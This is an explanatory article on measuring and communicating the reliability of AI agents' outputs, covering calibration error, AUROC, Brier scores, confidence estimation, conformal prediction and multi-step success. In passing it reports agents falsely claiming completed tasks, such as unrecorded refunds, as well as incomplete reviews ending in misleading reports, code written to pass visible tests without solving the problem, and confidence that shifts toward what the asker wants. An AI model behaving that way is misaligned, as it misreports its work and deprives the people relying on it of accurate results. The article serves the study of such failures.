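# Measuring and communicating how reliable an AI agent's outputs are

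## What a reliability score says and how to tell a good one

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that takes actions over one or more steps to complete a task. It may search a database, call a payment tool or write to a customer. The person or other agent who receives its work has to decide whether to rely on it, and checking everything would often take as much work as redoing the task. A reliability score is a number that informs that decision. Much of the mathematics for judging such scores comes from weather forecasting, where the same problem arose earlier. A forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains or it doesn't, and somebody wants to know whether the forecaster is any good.

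*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term false success for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system contradicts it. In the example that introduces the term, an airline's customer-service agent reports that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the passenger's card, but the airline's database has no record of a refund. Advani examined 9,876 runs, or complete attempts at a task, by agents from eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. False success occurred in 45% of the failed runs on airline tasks and 47% of those on retail tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in review work. Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on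 the model, ended in a misleading report.

Suppose the refund message goes to a second agent, which will close the passenger's complaint if the money has gone out. The second agent should check the database if it can. Often it can't, so it needs a reliability score along with the message.

### One output, one run, or the agent in general

That number could describe three things. It could be the probability that one output, the sentence about the $686, is true. It could be the probability that the whole run did what the passenger wanted. The refund may have gone through, but the passenger may now hold a ticket for the wrong day. Or it could be the agent's success rate over many tasks.

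Advani's counts show why the same claim of completion should get a different reliability score in different settings. Of 1,797 airline runs, 1,404 ended with the database in the right state, a general success rate of 78% across the pooled agents. About 177 of the failed runs ended with a false claim of completion. Even if every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, no more than about 89% of the claims were true. On the telecom tasks, where a simulated user can check the state independently of the agent, Advani found 15 false successes and 3,608 real ones. On the same assumption, fewer than one claim in 200 was false.

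All of these figures depend on an outcome label, which records whether an output or a run succeeded. In tau2-bench, a program compares the final state of the environment with the task's specification and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the label doesn't depend on the agent's own account. This check also defines success, sometimes too generously. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found breaches of procedure, such as skipped policy checks, in 27–78% of the runs that an earlier version of the benchmark counted as successes. A score could therefore predict the labels perfectly and still miss a refund that the agent had no authority to grant.

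### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 given as an estimate of the probability that an output is correct or that a run will succeed. The agent may state it when asked, or someone may compute it, for example from repeated answers. Checking confidence requires a set of tasks, each with a confidence and an outcome label, because a single confidence such as 0.7 is compatible with both success and failure.

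Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with observed frequency: of the cases given 80%, 80% succeed. Write *c* for the confidence and *y* for the outcome label, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration then requires, for every value *p* that the agent uses,

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid c=p)=p .$$

Calibration is easier to achieve than it looks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limiting case, an estimator that assigns every task the average success rate. This estimator is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which tasks are more likely to fail, because it lacks discrimination, the ability to rank successes above failures.

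The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the tasks into bins by confidence, compares the mean confidence in each bin with the success rate there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, acc is the success rate in that bin, and conf is the mean confidence in it. The best possible score is zero. Princeton's *Methodology*, which documents a framework for testing agents, uses ten bins of equal width.

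For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but the number has a plainer meaning. Take every possible pair of one successful and one failed task, count the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, count ties as half, and divide by the number of pairs:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_{+}\,n_{-}}$$

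where *n₊* and *n₋* are the numbers of successes and failures. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. To get a feel for the scale: when Advani had language models judge whether tau2-bench runs had succeeded, none separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC above 0.65, which means that the judge ranked about two pairs in three correctly. A simple classifier working from word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. So a language model's verdicts make poor outcome labels for this kind of failure.

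### Two agents, ten tasks

Agents A and B attempt the same ten tasks and succeed on the same seven. Agent A reports a confidence of 0.70 on every task. Agent B reports 0.95 on the seven where it succeeds and 0.35 on the three where it fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven successes | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Confidence on the three failures | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.14 |
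| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.0385 |

All of A's tasks fall into one bin, where confidence and success rate are both 0.70, so its calibration error is zero. A gives the same confidence to the success and the failure in all 21 pairs, so its ranking score is 0.5. B's reports fall into two bins, with gaps of 0.05 and 0.35 between confidence and success rate. Weighting each gap by the bin's share of tasks gives a calibration error of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.14. B gives the success higher confidence than the failure in every pair, so its ranking score is 1.

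B is worse calibrated than A but more useful to a delegator, the person or agent that hands over a task and must decide how far to rely on the result. With A, the delegator can either accept all ten results, including three failures, or check all ten. With B, it can accept seven and check three. B's numbers would still mislead a delegator that took them literally. If it were willing to accept a one-in-three chance of success, it would accept the results marked 0.35, all of which failed.

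The example is deliberately extreme. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models for their confidence on three sets of test questions, and AUROC and calibration error ranked the models in the same order, apart from one tie on calibration error. GPT-5.2 did best on both (0.88 and 0.08) and Qwen3-30B did worst (0.74 and 0.17). The study tested single answers rather than agents' runs. A model can still do well on one measure and badly on the other, and someone who reads only the calibration error can't tell when that happens.

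### The Brier score and its parts

The last row of the table is a measure that responds to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Agent A's score is (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²)/10 = 0.21, and Agent B's is (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.35²)/10 = 0.0385. The score comes from Brier's work at the U.S. Weather Bureau. His *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) includes an example that matches Agent A, in which rain fell on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart and gave a probability of 0.3 each time would score 0.42, while the actual forecaster in the example scored 0.19. Brier's formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and his 0.42 is 0.21 on the scale used here.

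In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, writes them out for forecasts that take a limited number of distinct values. Let *P_k* be the *k*-th value, *n_k* the number of tasks that received it, *f_k* the success rate on those tasks, and *ȳ* the success rate over all tasks. Then

$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

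The first term has an unfortunate name, reliability, because it does not measure whether an agent is reliable in the ordinary sense. It is a penalty for miscalibration, and its best value is zero. Resolution rewards an agent for giving different numbers to groups of tasks that succeed at different rates. The base-rate term, which Murphy called uncertainty, depends only on how often the tasks succeed. For A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.21, and for B it is 0.0385 − 0.21 + 0.21.

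In Siegert's derivation, the reliability term is the amount by which an agent's score improves when each stated confidence is replaced with the success rate observed at that value. For B, this means changing 0.95 to 1 and 0.35 to 0, which lowers its score from 0.0385 to zero, though ten tasks are far too few to justify such relabelling in practice. Relabelling can't help A, because A gives every task the same confidence and would still do so afterwards. Anyone who has the outcome labels can therefore correct poor calibration without changing the agent, but correcting poor discrimination requires new information about the tasks.

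The split also gives a minimum standard. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful when its resolution exceeds its reliability term, or equivalently when its Brier score is below the base-rate term. B's score is well below the base-rate term, but A's only equals it. Anyone who knew that seven tasks in ten succeed could have produced A's numbers without looking at the tasks.

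Comparing raw Brier scores can mislead because they include the base-rate term. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks and always reports 0.95 confidence scores 0.0475. That is nearly as good as B despite no discrimination, because its tasks are easier. Princeton's "predictability" measure has the same problem because it is one minus the Brier score, which gives this agent 0.95 and B 0.96. Comparing each score with its own base-rate term removes most of the problem, but Siegert warns that even this reference is often too easy to beat when outcomes follow a pattern. For instance, if refunds fail more often than seat changes, a delegator who knows this can make better predictions than the overall average without seeing the agent's confidence.

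### Why honest reporting gets the best Brier score

Brier's motive was partly about incentives. Forecasters who knew the scoring system could "hedge" and state something other than what they believed would happen, and Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Suppose the agent believes that a task will succeed with probability *p* and reports *q*. The Brier score that it should expect is

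$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so every other report makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score stops rewarding honesty if the distance between confidence and outcome is not squared. An agent that believes 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it claims certainty. Counting only whether the confidence fell on the correct side of one half is a milder failure. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) classes that rule as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report earns the best expected score but other reports can tie with it. For example, 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same mark. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened,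 and it has no upper limit. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 out of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Just one of those errors would make its average logarithmic score infinite, while the Brier penalty for it is 1.

Calibration error does not penalize an agent for discarding information about which tasks will fail. B could reduce its error from 0.14 to zero by reporting 0.70 on every task, as A does. An operator who selects agents on calibration error alone rewards that change. AUROC measures how well the scores rank successes above failures, but not whether they match actual success rates. B would keep its perfect AUROC of 1 if it reported 0.02 on the successes and 0.01 on the failures.

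A proper scoring rule rewards an honest probability of whatever the outcome labels record, even when the labels are wrong. Advani found that language-model judges rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed" when the runs ended with confident language, regardless of the real outcome. If such a judge supplies the labels, the best-scoring report is the probability that the judge will label the run completed.

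### How the bins change the calibration error

Another agent might attempt twenty tasks, reporting 0.81 confidence on ten, all of which succeed, and 0.89 on the other ten, of which seven succeed. With ten bins of equal width, all twenty tasks fall between 0.8 and 0.9. The mean confidence and the success rate in that bin are both 0.85, so the calibration error is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and each has a gap of 0.19, so the calibration error is 0.19 even though the agent's results are the same. The ten-bin figure doesn't show that the agent is more confident on the tasks where it does worse. Its AUROC is about 0.21, and its Brier score of 0.141 is worse than the 0.1275 it would get by reporting 0.85 on every task.

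Adding more bins doesn't always help, because a bin with only three tasks in it will show a gap by luck alone. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found by simulation that each sample size has a number of bins with the least bias, and that this number grows with the sample. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator for the version of the error that squares the gaps is guaranteed to approach the true value without some assumption about how success varies with confidence. Intuitively, if every task has a different confidence, the evaluator sees only one outcome per value, which isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

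Language models can also leave most bins sparse or empty because they repeat a few confidence values. In Dai and Wang's data, the three most common values covered between 78% and 92% of each model's answers. A calibration error therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of tasks and how they drew the bins, and a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two agents may come from the binning. The Brier score can be calculated without bins, but its three parts need them when confidences vary continuously. Siegert points out that the parts may then not add up to the score.

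### Reliability, reputation and trust

An agent's reliability is how often it succeeds at a given kind of task under given conditions, whether or not anyone has measured it. It may differ a good deal between seat changes and refunds. Reputation is an estimate of reliability that several parties build from their reports and share among themselves, and it can be out of date or wrong.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand tasks to one another, distinguishes an agent's reputation, which is its public and verifiable history, from trust, which is private to the delegator and depends on the context. The paper uses "trust" for both the delegator's degree of belief in the agent and the threshold the delegator sets, but these should change for different reasons. The belief should depend on evidence, so every failed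 refund ought to lower it. The threshold should depend on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone could undo it, so a thousand more successful seat changes should not alter it. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task, and the delegator can turn it down without having misjudged it.

Tomašev and colleagues also use the term "trust calibration" to mean that the delegator's trust matches what the agent can do. Calibrated confidence helps with that but doesn't guarantee it, since the delegator may ignore or misread the number, and an agent that was well calibrated on past tasks may not be on a new kind of task. In the refund case, the second agent might receive the message with a stated confidence of 0.95, know that about nine in ten such claims have held up before, and set its own confidence at 0.9. That would be enough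 for drafting a reply that a person will read before it is sent. If closing the complaint requires 0.98, the agent should find someone who can check the database.

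## Estimating confidence in a single output

In the refund example, the message arrived with a confidence of 0.95. The agent may have stated that number when asked, or its operator may have computed it from the language model's internal probabilities, from several answers to the same question, or from a separate check of the output. Each method misses different errors, so it matters to the delegator which one produced the number. All of them are easiest to apply to a single answer, and a run of many steps adds further problems.

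### Self-reported confidence

The operator adds an instruction to the question, asking for an answer and the probability that it is correct. This adds a few words to the output and works with any model that returns text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, describes early versions of this method, including a GPT-3 model that researchers fine-tuned to state confidences such as "61%". It also describes a later study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that models such as GPT-4 were overconfident and that no single way of prompting fixed this across models and datasets.

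Some large models now do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions that were written for the test and kept private. Some required arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter asked for details that only someone present could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

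An accurate model can easily beat random guessing, so a more demanding baseline is to report the model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so reporting 0.827 every time would have scored 0.143. The model's score was 28% better. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, answered only 70.5% correctly but scored 0.105, about 50% better than a constant report of 0.705. The volunteer's confidence was more informative than the model's about which answers were wrong, though one volunteer is weak evidence.

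Small models can be much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

A stated confidence is also generated text, like the output it describes, and the wording of the request can change it. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that such reports shift toward what the asker seems to want. A delegator who asks "You're sure the refund went through?" may therefore get a higher number than one who asks neutrally.

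### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. An operator with access to these probabilities can estimate confidence in an answer by averaging or multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as confidence in answer B. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4. In those measurements, the probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but later reinforcement learning made them less so.

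Confidence is harder to estimate for free text because the same fact can be worded in many ways. If a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of three sentences that all mean "the refund has gone out", each sentence looks doubtful, even though the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to their shared meaning.

The probabilities of an answer's tokens can also be poorly calibrated when a model reasons in writing before it answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged these probabilities for a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The averages ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method in the study (AUROC 0.72), but their calibration error was 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer in its reasoning, so the answer's tokens were nearly certain by the time it wrote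 them.

### Agreement among repeated answers

An operator can estimate confidence in an answer by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and calculating the share of samples that agree with the answer. This method needs only the model's text output, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one.

Comparing answers word for word would again treat different wordings as disagreement. Semantic entropy, a measure by Farquhar and colleagues, avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *K* samples form *M* groups and group *k* has a share *p_k* of the samples, the semantic entropy is

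$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k\ln p_k .$$

Suppose an operator asks an agent ten times how long a refund takes. Six answers mean seven days, three mean twenty and one means thirty. The entropy of these meanings is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. Zero would mean complete agreement, and the maximum for ten samples is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A word-for-word comparison would give 2.30 for ten differently worded answers, even if they all meant seven days.

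The entropy describes the whole set of answers, so "seven days" and "thirty days" both get 0.90. Their vote shares, 0.6 and 0.1, distinguish them. Neither entropy nor vote share is automatically a calibrated probability.

Sampling works well when a model makes up a different answer each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Sampling works badly when the model repeats its mistake. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 every time, though the answer is 1. Answers that fall into two groups have an entropy of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so these wrong answers look more reliable than the refund answers above.

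Comparing even two samples can remove many errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and then judge whether their own two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell less, from 30% to 20%, and its correct answers fell from 37% to 34%.

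Lin and colleagues note that grouping by meaning is harder for actions than for text. Two refund commands that differ by one digit in the booking number look almost identical but pay different passengers.

### Probes of a model's internal states

While a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. For a linear probe, the operator collects answers with outcome labels, records the activations *φ* for each answer, and fits weights *θ* so that

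$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot\varphi}}$$

predicts whether the answer is correct. A fitted probe costs almost nothing to run, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. This avoids both the outcome labels and the cost of repeated sampling at the time of use, but a probe trained this way will also inherit semantic entropy's blindness to repeated mistakes.

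Probes suggest that a model's stated confidence leaves out information about accuracy that is present in its activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the activations that tracks accuracy and is well calibrated, and another, almost perpendicular to it (cosine similarity below 0.04), that tracks stated confidence. Adjusting the activations so that the stated confidence matched the internal estimate of accuracy substantially reduced calibration error.

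Probes don't always work this well. Damani and colleagues fitted one to the last layer of their model and got an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA. A probe's performance probably depends on the model, the layer and the labels, so an operator should test it on the tasks where it will be used.

### A separate checker

For code, the checker can be a test suite, a set of programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. The result is usually pass or fail, and turning it into a probability requires knowing how often the tests are wrong. Suppose 70% of an agent's patches are correct, and the tests pass 95% of the correct patches and 30% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 patches, 665 correct and 90 wrong ones pass, so a patch that passes has an 88% chance of being correct. A patch that fails still has a 14% chance. If the agent can see the tests, a pass is weaker evidence that the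 patch is correct, because the agent may write code that passes them without solving the problem.

Where no such test exists, a second language model can judge the answer. This judge may make the same mistakes as the first model or be swayed by confident wording, as the judges in Advani's study were. Training it on labelled answers can help. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge answers and compared it with the other methods on the same answers, 63% of which were correct. They also averaged results over six other sets of questions, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

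| Source of confidence | AUROC on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | AUROC elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Trained second model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The HotpotQA calibration errors make the probe and the second model look better than they are. Reporting 0.63 for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.233. The second model scored 0.22, only slightly better, and the probe scored 0.24, slightly worse. Both were close to Agent A in the earlier example, which gave every task the same well-calibrated number. The token probabilities, by contrast, ranked the answers best but were far too high.

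### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Scores that rank well but have the wrong values are the easiest to repair. The operator collects tasks with scores and outcome labels, fits a function from score to success rate, and applies it to later scores. Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, uses an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here *s* is the original score and *q* is the corrected confidence. The operator chooses *a* and *b* to get the best logarithmic score on the labelled tasks. When the original score is a probability *c*, a common choice for *s* is its log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

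Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 0.95 and on 50% of those where it reports 0.70. The log-odds of the two reports are 2.94 and 0.85, and those of the success rates are 1.39 and 0. The curve that fits both pairs has *a* ≈ 0.66 and *b* ≈ −0.56. It also corrects values that the operator has not yet seen, so a report of 0.90 becomes about 0.71.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher score never receive a lower corrected confidence, so the correction doesn't have to be S-shaped. Suppose an agent reports 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on ten tasks each and succeeds on four, six, five and eight of them. The success rates at 0.7 and 0.8 are in the wrong order, so the method pools those two groups and gives both 11/20, or 0.55. The corrected values are 0.40, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.80. This flexibility requires more data, because a small group can receive an extreme value. If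 the top group contained only three tasks and all succeeded, the method would assign it a confidence of 1.

Platt scaling with a positive *a* doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression preserves the order except where it creates ties. The operator has to test the correction on fresh tasks, because it will look better than it is on the tasks used for fitting. A correction fitted on seat-change tasks may be wrong for refund tasks.

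### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single confidence score. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the cup in the dishwasher, but there are two cups on the table. A language model gives each possible action a probability. The robot should act if only one action is plausible and ask for help if several are, so it needs a probability cutoff for what counts as plausible.

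The operator sets the cutoff from *n* past tasks for which the right action is known. Each task gets a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. To keep the right action in the set at least 1 − *α* of the time, the operator sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q̂*. On a new task, the prediction set contains every action whose probability is at least 1 − *q̂*.

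With 99 past tasks and *α* = 0.1, the operator takes the 90th score. If that is 0.72, the set contains every action with a probability of at least 0.28. If the model gives 0.55 to the blue cup, 0.35 to the red cup and 0.10 to leaving both, the set contains two actions and the robot asks which cup to take. If the blue cup gets 0.85, the robot takes it without asking. The robot should also ask for help if the set is empty.

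The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the past tasks and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new task's score is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 ranks, apart from ties, and has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets larger, so the robot asks more often.

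The exchangeability assumption can fail if the robot moves to a different kitchen or if an action changes later tasks. Lin and colleagues warn that it may also fail when several agents communicate, because their errors depend on one another.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all tasks, including those where the robot asks for help. Suppose the set contains one action on 60% of tasks, and all the misses, which occur on 10% of all tasks, fall within that 60%. The robot would then be wrong one time in six when it acted alone. An operator who cares about unassisted actions has to measure their error rate separately.

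### Why pretraining leads to false statements

The corrections above change the confidence but not the answer, and some wrong answers result from how language models learn. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a pretrained model that is calibrated in a particular sense must produce some falsehoods, even if all its training text is true.

Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which no general rule can predict. Each of the *n* training documents contains at most one such fact. Let *m* be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. If unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, then with at least 99% probability over training sets,

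$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\; m-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a standard estimate of how much of the distribution the data missed. A model that reproduces the frequencies of natural text must assign about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

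*Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probability is spread over facts. The bound also does not explain invented references to well-known articles, since those articles usually appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause these errors.

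"Calibrated" here describes how often the model generates a statement compared with how often it occurs in natural text, not the confidence the model attaches to an answer. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements but is badly calibrated in this sense. The theorem is therefore compatible with a model that reports honest probabilities and abstains when they are low. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, on the grounds that a model can abstain.

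### How grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and both an error and "I don't know" earn 0. Even an answer with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, so guessing always has a higher average score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used evaluations for their 2026 paper and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

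A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining earns nothing, an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the grader sets

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so an answer with exactly a 75% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining. For *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9.

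Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so a model can adjust to it. They tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using an equivalent rule that gives partial credit for abstaining. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the two-sample check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when asking real questions, and that a model that does well with explicit rules may still misjudge the stakes without them.

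AA-Omniscience, a factual test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives more recent figures. It adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error, so answering improves a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra leads with an index of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so its index implies that it got about 24% wrong and abstained on only 9%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it got about 73% wrong instead of abstaining. An earlier 2026 table from Artificial Analysis implies that the same rate was about 86% for GPT-5.5. At the test's launch, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported 81% for GPT-5.

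With a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.1's answers would have scored about −5 instead of 43, although the model might have abstained more under that rule. The index tests only the decision to answer or abstain, so it can't show whether answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

### Training with a proper score

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning has the same flaw as right-or-wrong tests, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues had their model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward:

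$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

Here *y* is again the outcome label. Because the Brier score is proper, a model whose answer has probability *p* of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting *p*. That expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The logarithmic score would not work in the same formula. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence would earn 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1.

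On HotpotQA, this reward reduced the calibration error of self-reports from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised their AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the six other sets of questions in Damani and colleagues' study, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. That is still large enough that operators should check the model's confidence on their own tasks before relying on it. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

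## Estimating whether a multi-step task will succeed

An agent that handles a refund has to find the booking, check the fare rules, send the payment and write to the passenger. Multiplying the confidences for these steps can give a badly wrong forecast of whether the whole run will succeed, even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Why step confidences don't multiply

Lin and colleagues show this with two steps and one fair coin. Suppose both steps succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 on each is calibrated. Multiplying the confidences gives 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The same confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds.

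The step confidences leave out how the steps depend on each other. An agent that misreads the booking number will probably get both the fare check and the payment wrong, so failures cluster in the same runs, and more runs have no failures than if the steps were independent. Doing one step well can also make another more likely to fail, for example if a slow, careful fare check uses up the time the payment needed.

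For two steps with success rates *p₁* and *p₂* and a correlation *ρ* between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9 and their outcomes are independent, the probability that both succeed is 0.81. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. It must be between 0.80 and 0.90 whatever the correlation, so assuming independence causes only a small error for two reliable steps. The error can grow much larger over many steps, and with more than two steps, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the probability that all of them succeed.

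### The product that does work

Multiplication is exact if each factor is the right probability. Let *q_t* be the chance that step *t* succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded, and let *λ_t* = 1 − *q_t* be the chance that the first failure comes at step *t* if none has come before. The reliability *R* of a run with *T* steps is then

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t).$$

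The *q_t* are called survival factors because statisticians use the same product to study how long patients or machines last. In the first coin example, the second step is certain to succeed once the first has, so the product is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. In the second example, it is 1/2 × 0 = 0.

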